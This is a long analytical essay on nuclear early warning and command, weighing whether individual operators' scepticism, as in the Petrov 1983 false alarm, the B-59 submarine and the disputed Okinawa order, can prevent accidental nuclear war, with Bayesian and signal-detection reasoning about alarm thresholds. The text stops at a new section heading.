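# Can the scepticism of individual operators prevent catastrophic nuclear error?

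## How a nuclear warning reaches a decision

States with nuclear weapons watch constantly for missile attack, and the United States can answer one within minutes. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and rules by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of its own nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American version has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. It has to meet two conflicting demands, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe as an "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order.

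A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is none, and a miss is a real attack that somebody dismisses or does not report. There is a long record of false alarms. In 1960 echoes from the moon set off a false warning at a radar in Greenland, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. On 3 October 1979 a radar station in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile. Five weeks later a technician put a training tape of a large Soviet attack into a live warning computer, and screens showed 1,400 missiles heading for North America.

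None of these led to a launch, in some of the known cases partly because people on duty did not believe the warning. The most famous of them is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a satellite warning to be false in 1983. Chatham House, a London think tank, observes that human judgement has often averted disaster in such incidents, but says it is uncertain whether that judgement will be enough to prevent every future one. How reliable this safeguard is depends on who these people are and what the system allows them to do. This report uses "operator" for anyone between sensor and launch who can use their judgement to pass on or stop a warning or an order, from the officer at a console to a four-star general to the crew in a missile silo's control centre. The term excludes national leaders, who are a separate case.

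### Thirty minutes, step by step

The American process is the best documented. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, laid it out minute by minute for a missile fired from Russia, which takes about half an hour to arrive. Unless another source is cited, the times below come from his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). They are an expert's reconstruction, and a real crisis might not follow them.

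About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of the rocket, whose engines burn for four to seven minutes. The satellite immediately sends its data to warning teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America; at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of US nuclear forces; and at the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. Ground radars, which would provide physically different evidence, do not detect the missile until 10 to 15 minutes after launch.

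Software processes satellite signals before any person sees them. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, explain that computers compare the signals with preset thresholds, such as a large enough heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, and raise an alert automatically when a signal exceeds them. The software then calculates where and when each missile will land, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases to estimate whether the alert is genuine. Analysts verify the output, but they have so little time that the software does much of the calculation. Software that assesses a situation or recommends an action to a human decision-maker is called a decision support system. In a 1980 memo to President Carter, published by the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that short missile flight times made a "semi-automated"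 warning system necessary.

Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of this software now uses artificial intelligence. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration is already under way. Two months later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into these systems. Either way, software has already interpreted the information that the duty officer receives.

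A 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which Hayes obtained in redacted form and examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026), divides the duty officer's job into three parts. (STRATCOM may have replaced it since.) Detection means telling a launch from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare or interference. Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens anyone the United States wants to protect. Notification means passing the result to the command centres. STRATCOM admits in the instruction that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Most of the work is routine, including deciding that a launch is harmless. On a quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that handles the satellite data, the crew sees roughly six to 20 missiles.

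By minute 4, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America is under nuclear missile attack. That gives them about three minutes from the first plume, which is probably enough time to ask whether the equipment is working but not much else.

Saltini and colleagues write that an alert in the US system requires at least two different and independent sensor systems, such as a satellite and a radar. Yet in Blair's timeline the warning teams report, and the president may already be on the line, before any radar has picked up the missile. The two accounts are consistent only if "alert" means something more formal than that first call. If Blair is right, the decision whether to contact the president rests on heat data and whatever the people in the room know about the state of the world.

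Their commanders then judge how much confidence to place in the warning. If confidence is medium or high, the president gets a call between minutes 4 and 9 while staff try to bring advisers into a conference. If it is "no confidence", the process can stop there, as it did in June 1980, when a faulty minicomputer at NORAD put false missiles on the screens of other command centres. According to a document held by the National Security Archive, officers convened a conference two minutes after the first false display, and NORAD immediately reported no confidence in it. By then, bomber crews had received orders to go to their aircraft and start their engines. They stood down 17 minutes after the display appeared. According to Brown's memo, the crews had to move so quickly because the bombers waited on the ground, so their alert level had to go up on any indication of missiles, however doubtful.

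Such conferences were frequent. Hayes, drawing on a 1985 thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, reports that routine missile conferences more than doubled between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, and that conferences to evaluate a possible threat rose fourfold. Only six events reached a threat assessment conference, the more serious stage, so most warnings are filtered out well below the president.

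Around minute 9 or 10, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat, the options for responding and their consequences (mainly how many Russian civilians each would kill), and recommends one. Other senior American officials join the conference if they can get on the line in time, but in exercises and real events they sometimes fail to. Blair adds that they only listen unless the president asks for their views. Only the president can order nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president needs nobody's agreement to give the order, and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule it. In India and Pakistan, by contrast, collective bodies under the prime minister oversee the weapons.

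Estimates of the president's thinking time vary. Blair allows roughly seven minutes, from minute 10 to minute 17, but new briefings take up some of that time because the radar confirmation arrives partway through. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at less than ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, estimates "at best 2-3 minutes". The figures differ because analysts set aside different amounts of time for everything else in the half-hour, and none leaves time to investigate anything. A president can question the briefers, choose a prepared strike plan, or wait.

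If the president chooses a strike, the Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity with a code and sends out an order about half the length of a tweet. The order reaches the crews by minute 20, and they have about two minutes to authenticate it, assign targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals. It contains a launch time, the strike option to execute and a set of codes. It contains nothing about the evidence for an attack, so the crews can't use it to judge whether the warning was genuine. They can judge whether the order itself is genuine, but even that is not always simple. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. Nobody can reverse the order once it has gone out, a point for which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*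 (2024) cites Blair.

### Launch on warning

This hurry follows from one policy, launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. Officials often call the same policy "launch under attack", and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, though the National Security Archive (2019) notes that some commanders reserved the second for a launch that waits for confirmation. The case for the policy is that missiles in silos cannot move, so an attacker may destroy them if they are not launched in time. An attacker who knows that they may already have been launched has less reason to attack.

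The cost in time is easy to work out from Blair's figures. The first warheads land at about minute 27. Detection, assessment and briefing take the first 10 minutes, sending and authenticating the order takes 5, and firing the missiles out of their silos takes another 5:

27 − 10 − 5 − 5 = 7 minutes to decide.

Missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about 15 minutes. The fixed steps take 20, so on these figures the president would have no time to decide, and everyone involved would have to rush or skip steps or give up on launching before the missiles land. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, identified an attack aimed at the national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time in one of its studies.

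A state willing to absorb a first strike has no such deadline. In Blair's scenario, American submarines would not begin firing until minute 35, after the Russian warheads had started to land. Shanahan points out that in other kinds of crisis, leaders may have days or weeks.

American officials have argued about launch on warning since before the technology existed. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy, reportedly told a general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if avoiding it took 10,000 missiles. The option still entered the US war plan in the late 1970s. William Odom, then on the White House national security staff, objected in 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the missiles was under way. Under Reagan's 1981 guidance, which the National Security Archive has published, the United States would not rely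 irrevocably on launch on warning but would leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would use the option. Public remarks by Vladimir Putin in 2018 strongly suggest that Russia has a similar posture.

Launch on warning is only an option, as its defenders point out, and a president can always wait for better information. But the people lower down still have to assess a warning fast enough to keep that option open, whether or not anyone uses it. Proposals to drop launch on warning are largely attempts to remove this time pressure.

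### Doubting, not reporting, refusing

Operator scepticism is an operator's readiness to treat a warning or a machine's recommendation as possibly false and to act on that doubt. An officer who privately thinks a warning is false but passes it on as genuine does nothing to prevent an error. Accounts of near misses also tend to treat as one act three separate acts that different people perform with different information.

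Doubting a warning is part of an operator's job. The procedure allows operators to report "no confidence" in a warning, and NORAD did so in June 1980 without disobeying anyone. It reported its doubt up the chain of command, where other people could check it.

An operator who declines to report a warning takes the decision away from everyone above them. For regional warning (alerts to US forces abroad about shorter-range missiles), the 2011 instruction, as quoted by Hayes, counts it as "mission failure" if the operator does not release a missile event that meets the release criteria. A report of an event that never happened is a "false report", which the operator must cancel. Regional commanders have openly accepted more false reports in exchange for speed. In peacetime their operators must take two separate actions to release a report, which guards against slips, but in a crisis the site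 commander may cut this to one. Different rules, with a far stricter standard, govern warning of an attack on the American homeland. One officer who stayed silent about such an attack would not achieve much, because the satellite data go to several centres at once.

The people who could refuse a launch order are at the end of the chain and have seen none of the sensor data. Military law requires them to follow legal orders from a competent authority. The Congressional Research Service judges that doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. A launch officer might also refuse without doubting the warning, because they think that killing millions in return is wrong.

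Official promises to keep a "human in the loop" plainly cover the leader's decision to launch, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, finds it unclear whether they also cover the assessment of early-warning data.

### The argument for relying on operators

Brown conceded in 1980 that the automated parts of the system would mislead "from time to time". He also assured Carter, in a line that Time magazine later reprinted, that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. An assurance like that depends on somebody noticing the ambiguity and doing something about it. Spelled out, the argument for relying on operators has four premises:

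1. Serious false alarms will recur.
2. When one does, someone able to stop it will doubt it.
3. That person will act on the doubt, despite orders, the machine and the clock.
4. The same doubt will not block so many real warnings that states remove the discretion.

The argument needs all four conditions. If serious false alarms stopped, operators would have nothing to catch. If nobody well placed doubted a false warning, or somebody did but still passed it on as genuine, it would reach the president with little time to decide. And if operators dismissed real attacks too, a government that wants weapons that always work would take the decision away from them.

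## What the cases of individual restraint show

People who trust operators to catch a false warning usually argue from examples. According to Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 study of near misses, individuals using their own judgement, often disobeying protocol, have "on several occasions saved the day". Petrov's case is the best known. In another, as the story is usually told, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov refused to let his captain fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A story about a mistaken American launch order on Okinawa that same month may not be true at all.

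### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

The radars that ringed the Soviet Union could not detect a warhead until it rose above the horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimate that this gave Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes' warning. To extend that to perhaps 30 minutes, the military built Oko ("eye"), satellites that monitored American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines. Oko formally entered service in December 1982, but according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019), it was not fully ready.

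Computers at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow, processed the satellite data and determined whether it showed a launch. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, writes on his blog, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), that the designers were particularly proud of automating this assessment. The duty officer's job was to validate the computers' results.

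On the night of 26 September 1983, that officer was Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel. He was covering for a sick colleague, according to a Chatham House study. He was an unusual person to have at the console because his main job was improving Oko's software, and he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer.

Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer reported one missile from the United States, then four more, and the warning changed to "missile attack". It gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not show a launch.

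The probable cause was sunlight reflected from high clouds. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up and that its line of sight to the Malmstrom missile field in Montana continued towards the sun. Its designers had chosen a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the equinox, however, high clouds could reflect sunlight straight into the sensor, with little air above them to weaken it. As different clouds did so, the computer counted new launches. This is an inference, since Forden and colleagues do not establish that there were high clouds over Montana that night, but the explanation fits the finding of the Soviet investigating commission, which reportedly blamed software that misread the signal in difficult lighting.

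If the alarms came from a reflection visible from only one position, the five reported launches were one error repeated, and the later alarms were no further evidence of an attack. But in Chatham House's account, Petrov checked other Oko satellites and found that their readings matched, which such a reflection would not explain.

### Why Petrov doubted it

Petrov gave several reasons over the years, some better than others. The one he repeated most was the number of missiles. His briefings had described an American attack as massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. This inference was sound given what he had learned, but it would have failed against an enemy who began with a small strike, for instance on the leadership.

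Petrov was also familiar with Oko, the warning system, which was new and known to give false alarms. In a BBC interview, *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that a signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and that he doubted a real one could have passed them all under the circumstances. The top reliability rating therefore made him more suspicious. An officer who knew less about the software would probably have trusted the same rating.

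Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, although the leadership above him feared one. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and the KGB had been collecting signs of an American first strike since 1981.

Petrov's weakest reason for doubting the alarm was that ground radars, which he trusted more than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch. Radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so in the first minutes its operators would have seen nothing even if the attack had been real. The blank picture from the satellite's sensors may also have been weak evidence, if Chatham House is right that bad weather prevented a visual check.

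All this left him undecided. "I was only 50/50," he told the Associated Press in an interview published by the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He reported the alarm as false anyway, and knew he had been right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

### What he reported, and what happened to him

In many retellings, Petrov kept the warning to himself. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that he decided not to notify his superiors, and Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". The BBC article opens with Petrov deciding not to report the launches, but later describes him telephoning army headquarters to report a malfunction. The telephone call is better supported, as it also appears in the articles based on his interviews with the Associated Press and Time, and in Podvig's reconstruction.

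Petrov probably could not have suppressed the alarm even if he had wanted to. Podvig concludes that it went automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed it. His account is better sourced than *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsigned list on the website GlobalSecurity, according to which the false warning went no further than the early-warning system's own command post. In Podvig's account, Petrov reported his doubt up the chain of command, as NORAD's officers had in June 1980.

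Petrov's decision was less disobedient than the story usually suggests. He did breach his instructions, as the BBC reports, because the protocol required the duty officer to base his decision on the computer readouts. But validating warnings was his job, and in TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) he dismissed the talk of heroism as nonsense and said he had just been doing his job.

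He gave conflicting accounts of his motive. In 2015 he told Time that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. In the Associated Press interview, published the same year, he said he had no time for such thoughts and was only trying to decide how reliable the computer was. The difference matters for anyone who wants to copy him, because an officer who judges reliability will sometimes confirm a warning, while one who cannot bear to start a war may dismiss a real attack as readily as a false one.

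Petrov's superiors did little to encourage other officers to follow his example. He recalled that Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile-defence forces, praised him at first. Investigators then pressed him on why he had not written everything down at the time, and he was reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. He believed they wanted a scapegoat for flawed equipment. A reward, he said in 2004, would have meant that "someone would have had to take the rap", and the likely candidates included the eminent scientists who had designed the system. The incident stayed secret until Votintsev disclosed it after the Soviet collapse, so for years other officers could not learn from it.

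### If another officer had confirmed the alarm

Petrov was sure that his colleagues would have raised the alarm. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others had learned to give and obey orders. Blair, who had met him, thought that Petrov's training had not conditioned him to accept a computer's assessment as final. *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2017) goes further and suggests that an officer who simply trusted the system might have brought about "worldwide thermonuclear war".

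Some evidence on how other Soviet officers behaved is more favourable to them than Petrov's own assessment. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Podvig reports that one of about thirty centres obeyed and the rest recognised the order as an error. The message was an order to raise readiness rather than a warning of attack, and Podvig does not explain how the officers recognised the error, so the figure cannot simply be applied to Petrov's situation. Still, professional soldiers at nearly all the centres declined to follow an automatic order. The one centre that obeyed shows why it is risky to depend on whoever happens to be on duty.

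In January 1978 officers further up the Soviet chain of command caught a false alarm. The commander of a radar site in the Far East was demonstrating his equipment to a senior party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The simulated data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. In Blair's timetable for an American response, the launch order has reached the missile crews by that point. The comparison is rough because the flight times differ, but the Soviet correction would have come too late for a state that planned to launch that quickly.

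The main dispute is whether a confirmed alarm in 1983 would have led to a launch. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017), said that if Petrov had followed his training, we would now be talking about "the great nuclear war of 1983". According to a summary by the Russian outlet RTVI, Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argued in the journal *Survival* in 2026 that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, given how tense relations were.

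Podvig thinks this is wrong, because it assumes that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning as the United States did. He sets out the Soviet procedure as follows:

1. Command centres of the early-warning army and then the Air Defence Forces would assess an alarm and pass it to the General Staff, although some alarms went up automatically.
2. The duty officer there would call the national leadership, probably including the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
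3. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command removed the block.
4. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leadership could order a launch.

Soviet planners could wait before retaliating because they had designed their forces to absorb a first strike. Under the assumptions in one document that Podvig cites, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've pressed the button". Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation. That confirmation would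 have come before the first explosion, but a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds would have produced neither.

Blair (2014) contradicts them both, writing that the Soviets followed the American lead and adopted launch on warning. Podvig accepts that the procedure made such a launch technically possible. He relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because Soviet documents on these incidents barely exist. In a blog post he was certain that somebody would have recognised the alarm as false, but he also conceded that we "simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it. By 2025 he was calling it "likely" that somebody would have recognised the error.

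Podvig's case is nonetheless stronger, since he describes the steps and gives the military reasons for them, while Orlando, at least in RTVI's summary, relies on the general tension of the period. The best reason to doubt Podvig's case is that frightened people might not have followed the procedure as written. On 1 September, Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner after ground controllers confused it on radar with an American surveillance aircraft. The fighter pilot following it reported flashing lights, but this raised no alarm on the ground, and he received the order to fire. All 269 people on board died. Several people in the chain had a chance to question the identification, and none of them stopped the attack. However, the bar for destroying one aircraft is far lower than for a nuclear launch.

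It helps to separate the steps. If someone other than Petrov had been on duty, the chance of war that night would have been

P = a × b × c,

where a is the chance that the officer confirms the alarm, b the chance that the centres above and the leaders then believe it, and c the chance that they launch before anything explodes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of Petrov's colleagues would have confirmed it, so a is 0.5. On Orlando's view b and c are both close to 1, and the chance of war is close to 50 per cent. If b is 0.2 and c is 0.05, which is closer to Podvig's view, it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in 200. The estimates differ a hundredfold, and nothing about Petrov accounts for any of the difference.

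The worst plausible result, then, was probably a preliminary command. This would have enabled the forces to receive a launch order, and authorised a reserve command post to issue one if it detected nuclear explosions and lost touch with the leadership. That would have been serious in the autumn of 1983, but still well short of war.

Petrov's case, the most famous example of operator scepticism, comes from a system that was, if Podvig is right, built to tolerate an operator's mistake. An officer in his position would matter more in a system built to launch on warning. Russia may since have moved towards such a system. Its published doctrine of 2020 allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant mainly to keep an attacker guessing.

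### Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

The men aboard the Soviet diesel submarine B-59 had far fewer checks above them. On 27 October 1962, American warships enforcing the blockade of Cuba tracked the submarine and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew were exhausted, overheated and out of contact with Moscow.

In the popular version, as Sweeney tells it, the captain became convinced that war had broken out and wanted to fire the torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. Three officers had to agree, and the one who refused was Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who happened to be aboard.

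The evidence is thinner than the story suggests. Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive, assembled much of it in a 2005 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and in the archive's document collections. The main witness is Vadim Orlov, who led a signals-intelligence team on board and whose recollections appeared about forty years later. He remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting that the war might already have started and ordering the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov mentions no vote and no lone refusal.

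In a talk about the crisis in 1997, the year before he died, Arkhipov placed the dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired past the conning tower. A captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived to fight. His account is compatible with Orlov's, but they describe different scares. Much of what historians know about the Soviet side of the crisis comes from witnesses speaking decades later. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how conferences of former participants, which began in the late 1980s, revealed startling details, including the presence of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons on Cuba.

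There is good evidence that the submarine carried the torpedo and that the Americans harassed the submarine. The evidence for the captain's order is one eyewitness's plausible account. Arkhipov's decisive "no" is mostly a later embellishment, although having a calm senior officer beside the captain may well have prevented a launch.

B-59 may have been the more dangerous case, though the evidence for it is weaker. Podvig notes that crews took custody of naval nuclear weapons once they were aboard ship, and that Soviet weapons did not yet have locking devices that required a code. Firing still required authorisation from the high command, but no physical barrier enforced that rule, so only the people in the submarine could have stopped Savitsky if he had decided to break it. Even then, a single nuclear torpedo would not necessarily have led to general war. President Kennedy would have had to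 decide how to respond, and nobody knows what he would have done.

### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

The Okinawa story also dates from the last days of the Cuban crisis. John Bordne, who had served as an airman in an American missile unit on the island, said that crews there received a coded order to launch their nuclear cruise missiles, and that the codes matched. The senior launch officer, Captain William Bassett, found the order odd because the military had not gone to its highest level of alert and most of the targets on his list were outside the Soviet Union. He stalled and asked for confirmation. When a lieutenant at another site prepared to launch, Bassett sent armed men to stop him. Eventually an order came to stand down.

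Aaron Tovish, a disarmament campaigner, published this account in 2015, after Bassett had died. Other veterans of the missile units told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that it never happened, and no public document confirms that anyone sent the order. The claim rests essentially on Bordne's memory, so it should not count as an established case.

Bassett's case would be important if it were true, because it would show an operator at the very end of the chain rejecting an apparently authentic launch order, which neither Petrov nor Arkhipov did. He would have had to infer the mistake from circumstances that happened to look wrong. A mistaken order sent at the highest alert and listing only Soviet targets would have given him much less reason to doubt it.

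### Luck, prudence or procedure

Chatham House and Orlando similarly conclude from such cases that people averted disaster by departing from their instructions, and that the world was lucky to have them. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, rejects the appeal to luck. He reviews the alleged near misses since 1945 and concludes that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were careful, with rare exceptions, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear use.

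Tertrais and his opponents both credit human judgement, but they disagree about how common good judgement is. Safety depends heavily on who is on duty if few officers would have acted as Petrov did, but hardly at all if most would have. The mid-1970s alert order gives some support to Tertrais's view that most would have.

Some near misses have also been exaggerated, and not always by journalists. In January 1995 a Russian early-warning radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising the preliminary command, to confer with the military leadership. Podvig found no disinterested source to confirm this, and he found some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin only after the event. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably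 never reached the radar's operators.

Podvig gives most of the credit for the outcome in 1983 to the Soviet policy of waiting for explosions. He adds that operators found alarms easy to dismiss because they expected nuclear war to come only after a long crisis and knew their equipment was poor. Both conditions can change. An attack becomes more believable in a long crisis, and Podvig considers present hostility between the United States and Russia the most intense since 1962. If engineers make the equipment more reliable, operators will have less reason to question it, even when it is wrong. An operator who saw a warning of five missiles today, as Petrov did, might have fewer reasons to doubt it.

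### Why the cases give no success rate

Counting these incidents cannot establish that operators stop false warnings nearly every time, because every case available for study ended without nuclear war.

Studying only the false alarms that ended peacefully can make operators look more reliable than they are. If operators caught half of all false warnings and every one they missed led to war, a sceptical operator would be behind every alarm that ended peacefully. If procedures and leaders caught everything the operators missed, a sceptical operator would be behind only half of those alarms. The operators are equally good in both cases, but they look perfect in the more dangerous one because the alarms they missed ended in war and so are missing from the sample.

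Writers looking for individual restraint add to the distortion by collecting stories in which one person stood out. Few people have heard of the demonstration of January 1978, in which an alarm reached the General Staff before anybody cancelled it, because no one person stood out. Other cases remain secret. Andrew Bennett therefore expects the list of known close calls to remain biased and incomplete, and thinks that a better list could at most establish a lower bound on the risk.

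The number of cases is also very small, even if all three in this section, Okinawa included, are taken at face value. If each had carried a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war, all three would still have ended peacefully about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, three peaceful outcomes are therefore compatible with any risk from close to zero to about 63 per cent per case.

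The record is even less informative about misses, in which an officer dismisses a warning of a real attack. No state has suffered a nuclear missile attack since these warning systems came into use, so every warning of one has been false. An officer who dismissed them all without examining them would have been right every time, so correct dismissals don't show whether an officer would have recognised a real attack.

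## How much doubt is right, and how much operators differ

How sceptical operators should be depends on how likely an attack is at the time and on what their superiors will do with the warning. It makes no sense to ask for as much scepticism as possible, because an officer who dismisses every warning would be no use in a real attack.

### Doubt as a threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes how people make decisions from evidence of varying strength. An operator concludes that there is an attack only if the evidence is stronger than their decision threshold, which is high for a sceptical operator.

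Raising the threshold for treating a warning as real reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. Suppose an operator scores the evidence on a scale where harmless readings average 0 and real attacks average 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1, the operator mistakes 16 per cent of harmless readings for attacks and misses 16 per cent of attacks. With a threshold of 2, the operator mistakes only about 2 per cent of harmless readings for attacks but misses half the attacks. Reducing both errors takes better evidence, or more skill in reading it. If real attacks averaged 4 instead of 2, a threshold of 2 would keep both errors at about 2 per cent.

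Two officers can have equally clean records on false alarms for different reasons. One may know the equipment well enough to recognise a fault, as Petrov knew his software, while the other distrusts every alarm.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the case for an attack once an alarm has sounded. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

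odds of attack after the alarm = odds before it × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)

The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly the alarm points to an attack. The rule for setting the threshold follows from it. An operator should treat a warning as real when

likelihood ratio > odds against an attack beforehand × (cost of acting on a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

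The less likely an attack was to begin with, and the worse it would be to act on a false alarm, the stronger the evidence has to be.

### The same alarm in peace and in a crisis

A hypothetical sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a serious false alarm on one day in 1,000, or roughly once every three years. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990, so an alarm is strong evidence of an attack. But if the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm is still almost certainly false, because over 100,000 days the sensor would produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, one real one.

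Now suppose a crisis in which the daily chance of attack is 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such days, the sensor would detect 99 of the 100 expected attacks and raise about ten false alarms. An alarm would then be real about 91 per cent of the time, even though the sensor is the same.

| Daily chance of attack (illustrative) | False alarms for each real one | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 101 | 1% |
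| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 91% |

An officer who assumes every alarm is false will be right 99% of the time in the first row of the table but only 10% of the time in the last. That doubt is sound in peacetime but hardest to justify in a crisis, when a false alarm is also most likely to lead to war.

An operator in a crisis can still have good reason to doubt an alarm, but needs much stronger evidence. To bring the odds in the last row back to even, the operator needs a further observation that is ten times as likely if the alarm is false as if it is real. A blank picture from the satellite's camera might be enough, or an implausibly small number of missiles. To return to the level of doubt in the first row, the observation would have to be about 1,000 times as likely if the alarm is false, and a bad feeling about the computer is not evidence that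 strong.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. A daily chance of 1 in 100 is extremely high, since it would mean a 26 per cent chance of nuclear attack within a month. False alarms might also become more common in a crisis, as both sides move forces and watch each other more closely. If the invented sensor gave a false alarm on one day in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the alarm in the last row would be real only half the time.

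Governments also have to estimate the chance of an attack from ambiguous signs, and a frightened government sees many of them. In the early 1980s, according to Chatham House, Soviet intelligence officers in Britain had orders to watch the blood banks, because a rise in the price paid for blood might mean that the West was preparing to strike. Fear of this kind also encourages people to count their expectation of an attack twice, although under Bayes' rule it should count only once. Through what psychologists call confirmation bias, an officer who expects an attack may read a smudged sensor picture as missiles and then treat the picture as independent proof.

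### What each error costs

Whether an operator should act depends on how bad each error would be, as well as on how likely an attack is. If acting on a false alarm is R times as bad as missing a real attack, the operator should act once the chance of an attack exceeds R ÷ (R + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, that threshold is 50 per cent. For someone who thinks a mistaken launch is ten times worse than failing to retaliate in time, it is 91 per cent, the same as the chance of an attack in the crisis alarm above. At a hundred times worse, it is 99 per cent, well above that chance.

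Reporting a warning is a far smaller step than launching. If a false report does only a hundredth of the harm of a missed attack, the threshold for reporting drops to about a 1 per cent chance that the alarm is real, and even the peacetime alarm is just about worth reporting. An officer who thinks an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be false may therefore be right to pass it on, provided the officer reports that doubt too, as happened at NORAD in June 1980.

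A false report does little harm if the state waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates, but could be catastrophic if the state launches on warning. A state that launches on warning therefore has reason to set a higher threshold for reporting an attack. But it also loses more if it misses a real one, which is a reason to set the threshold lower. Submarines that can survive a first strike reduce the harm from missing an attack, so they allow everyone in the chain to be more sceptical.

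### Why armed forces want compliance

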